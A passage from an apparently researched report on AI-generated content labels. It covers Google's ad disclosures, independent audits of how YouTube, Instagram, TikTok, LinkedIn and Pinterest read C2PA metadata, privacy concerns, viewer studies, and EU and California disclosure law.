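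Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Expands AI Content Label Disclosure* that in November Google added California, South Korea and Vietnam to the places where it shows visible labels. He expected the list to keep growing.

The labels also appear on other companies' websites and apps, but only on some ads. In *AI labeling regulations* (2026), a July notice to publishers, Google said that labels might appear on ads bought through Google Ads or Display & Video 360. Its tools for publishers, who sell the advertising space, had no labelling feature of their own.

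*Publishers face Google AI ad labels in California, South Korea and Vietnam* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 12 November that Google was extending the same arrangement to the three new regions. If another company's automated system supplies the ad, Google adds no label and tells publishers to ask their buying partners how they plan to comply. If a publisher sells and places the ad directly, Google says the publisher should make sure the ad contains any disclosure it needs. PPC Land's conclusion in July that publishers carried no responsibility now looks too broad, at least for ads they place themselves.

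A reader in Los Angeles or Seoul could therefore see two AI-made ads on the same news page, one with Google's label and one without. The difference might reflect only which company's system each advertiser used to buy the space.

The wording of the labels was still changing in December. Earlier versions said that an ad was made with AI or edited with AI. *Google AI Disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026) described a new format that someone had spotted and posted on X: "AI Disclosure: Ad created or edited with AI." Viewers of this version can't tell whether AI generated the whole ad or only retouched a photograph, a distinction that the digital source type in a C2PA manifest can record.

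## What outside tests of AI labels found

YouTube states on its help pages when viewers should see an AI label. Since October 2025, journalists and researchers have tested whether the label appears by uploading AI-made files.

### One video on eight platforms

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had Content Credentials, including the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They then posted the clip to eight large social platforms in October 2025, using the default settings.

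Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the clip wasn't real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content," didn't mention AI and was in the description, which viewers had to click to see. None of the eight platforms kept the credentials on the video or let users inspect them. YouTube probably read the credentials before removing them, because the reporters hadn't changed the upload settings.

One clip is not enough to estimate a success rate. The result on stripped credentials is more convincing, because all eight services stripped them.

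### Indicator's two audits

Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta of Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks, Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55% of them correctly. The only AI videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own AI tool.

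Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is harder to excuse than missing a competitor's. Google's failures may be partly because it only began signing its Nano Banana Pro images the following month. By Indicator's second audit, Google was applying C2PA metadata more consistently.

For that audit, which Indicator published on 18 March 2026, Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. The IPTC, the news industry body whose unsigned metadata field Google reads in Search, then used the results to work out which signals each platform was reading.

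| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it appeared to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not the unsigned IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | Both, but not Google's version of C2PA |
| YouTube | About half | C2PA, but not the unsigned IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the unsigned IPTC field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | The unsigned IPTC field, but not C2PA |

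OpenAI and Google both record the digital source type inside a signed manifest, while Meta records it in ordinary, unsigned metadata. LinkedIn checked only for manifests, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but missed Meta's files. Pinterest checked both places but could read only OpenAI's version of C2PA, which is simpler than Google's, so it missed Google's files. Each platform therefore recognised files from two of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%.

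YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI and apparently missed Meta's files. If each company's tools supplied about a third of the videos, an overall labelling rate of about half would mean YouTube caught only around half of the videos from Google's own tools. It's also odd that YouTube ignored a field that Google Search reads. The IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places, which would save them from guessing what each platform checks.

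The first audit's 33% covers all five platforms together, while the second audit's figure of about 50% covers YouTube alone, so the two figures don't show a rise in YouTube's score. The audits also tested different mixes of files. The first included TikTok's own AI tool, while the second used tools from only three companies. The choice of tools greatly affects the score. In March, YouTube would have scored 100% on OpenAI's files alone and perhaps zero on Meta's. The device used for the upload also affected the result.

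Neither audit was designed to defeat the labels, but doing so takes very little skill. In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, Mantzarlis (2025) found that saving an AI video on his laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped the metadata that many services rely on. Cropping also worked.

### A later audit, after YouTube's changes

In May 2026 YouTube moved its labels to more visible places and began using its own detector. Four months later, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and X for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Not every tool could make both, so they had 17 files, 15 of which carried machine-readable signals that AI had made them. They uploaded the files on 21 September and checked for labels after 24 hours.

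The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram, the worst performer in March, labelled 14 of 17. YouTube received only the videos and labelled five of eight.

One of the five videos YouTube labeled came from the AI company Luma, whose files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. The label can't have come from C2PA data, so YouTube's new detector is the most likely explanation. YouTube missed a video from OpenAI, although it had labeled all of OpenAI's files in March. The test used only eight videos from one empty account, so it's hard to tell whether YouTube's labeling had gotten worse or the miss was a quirk of the test.

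The researchers also downloaded their posts and found that most of the original signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect marks in the content. YouTube had left C2PA data in some of the files, a small improvement on the Post's result a year earlier. However, the researchers downloaded the files through the uploader's account, so an ordinary viewer might not get the same ones.

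Uploading fresh AI files tests whether a platform reads signals that are still in the files. To test how platforms label other people's posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 had a platform label, again 33%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The true labelling rate could be lower, because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

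No published test of this kind appears to cover Google Search or Google's ads. Search would be fairly easy to test. Someone could put signed images on an ordinary website, wait for Google to index them and open "About this image". Ads would be much harder to test because an advertiser whose ad Google rejects cannot tell whether C2PA data played a part.

### Critics and the companies' replies

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator the March results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, said platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they wanted to.

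Google did not respond to Indicator's questions about the first audit. Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon had told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were one part of the company's strategy, adding, "We recognize adoption will take time and this work is ongoing."

That answer is fair where Google depends on others, such as camera makers and rival AI companies. It is much less convincing for videos from Google's own tools, because YouTube had been reading C2PA data since October 2024. The later audits found that labelling had improved, which gives Google some support. But legal deadlines were approaching during the same months, so the improvement doesn't show that voluntary commitments would have been enough.

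Adobe's Andy Parsons, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without displaying it. If he is right, a missing label doesn't prove that a platform failed to read the file. Richardson had described this kind of internal use for Google's ads. It may help a company's moderators, but it doesn't inform viewers. Parsons expected platforms to display more of the data in the following months.

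### Privacy and identity

More complete credentials would also create privacy problems. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, Kaye and Dixon (2025) examined what the records could reveal about the people who make and appear in media. An optional extension to C2PA lets people or organisations attach a verified identity to a file. Some photographers want this so that they get credit for their work, but others have good reasons to stay anonymous.

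C2PA lets people redact some information, such as location, and calls on product makers to let users opt in. Kaye and Dixon object that a product may not follow this guidance and that some kinds of data can't be redacted. They also note that C2PA acknowledges, in its assessment of possible harms, that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that state actors could misuse the system.

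A photographer at a protest might want to leave out the credentials to stay anonymous. But Kaye and Dixon warn that missing C2PA data can count against a file. The more platforms and viewers treat credentials as a sign of honesty, the more staying anonymous hurts that photographer's credibility. Google designed the Pixel 10's certificates to protect photographers' anonymity, but it can't control how other manufacturers, or governments that demand identification, use the standard.

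### Whether labels help viewers

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 85% of adults supported AI labels but only 34% had ever noticed one (*How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?*, 2025).

A label's position and wording both matter. In a 2026 experiment with video ads, described in TV Tech's *Study*, a text disclaimer in the first three seconds raised viewers' awareness that AI had made the ad by 28%. Keeping it on screen throughout raised awareness by 36%. Although 42% of viewers preferred an icon, it raised awareness the least. If the same holds on YouTube, a line of text inside a closed description probably reaches very few people.

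Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended, but also less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. They also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Participants seem to have treated the label partly as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only describes how the image was made.

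Incomplete labelling has a related side effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images were labelled, about the same proportion as YouTube labelled in March 2026. Participants then said whether they thought the events in the pictures had really happened.

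Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations. In the groups that saw labels, the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much. On these figures, labelling half the AI images still does more good than harm per image. But unlabelled fakes also seem more authentic, so a platform that labels only the easy cases somewhat helps people who strip the metadata.

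### What the law requires

EU and California law now require much of what the companies had promised voluntarily. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, and those that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover many of those who post deepfakes on social media.

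Platforms come under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but doesn't strictly require them, and it doesn't specify a detection method. YouTube could therefore argue that it complies without reading C2PA data.

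California's AI Transparency Act, which is more specific, also took effect on 2 August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. They must add provenance disclosures to AI-made images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. State authorities enforce the act, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that individuals can't sue under it.

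Compliance was patchy at first. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at thirteen companies, including Google, for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published ten days after the deadline. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one company's detector recognised every test image from its own generator. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone that October.

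From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, a 2025 amendment, requires large platforms to detect provenance data and make it available to users. It also says that, as far as technically feasible, they may not "knowingly strip" data or signatures that comply with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Duties for device makers begin in 2028.

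A platform might dispute whether C2PA's specification qualifies under the amendment because, as Golaszewski and colleagues stress, it is not a government or international standard. Lawmakers were also considering another bill, SB 1000, in 2026. A June analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes changes to the act's definition of provenance data, so the wording that applies in January may differ from the 2025 text.

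In the September 2026 tests, TikTok consistently attached signals from its own AI labels to downloaded files, and some files from YouTube still contained C2PA data. These results would make it harder for a platform to argue that it can't keep the data.
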